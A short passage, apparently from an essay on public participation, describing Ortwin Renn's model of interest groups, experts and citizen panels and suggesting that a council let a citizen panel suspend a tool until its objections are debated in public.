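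Officials can still hear people's concerns, add them to a table and do what they had already planned. In a model that the German sociologist Ortwin Renn and colleagues developed, interest groups list what matters, experts estimate the effects, and panels of citizens make recommendations. Ideally, the agency has promised beforehand to follow these recommendations if at all feasible. Organisers have used the model with some success in Western Europe, for example to choose sites for waste facilities. A council unwilling to make this promise could instead let the panel suspend the tool until councillors have debated the panel's objections in public. Councillors would still make the final decision, but ignoring the panel would delay the project.
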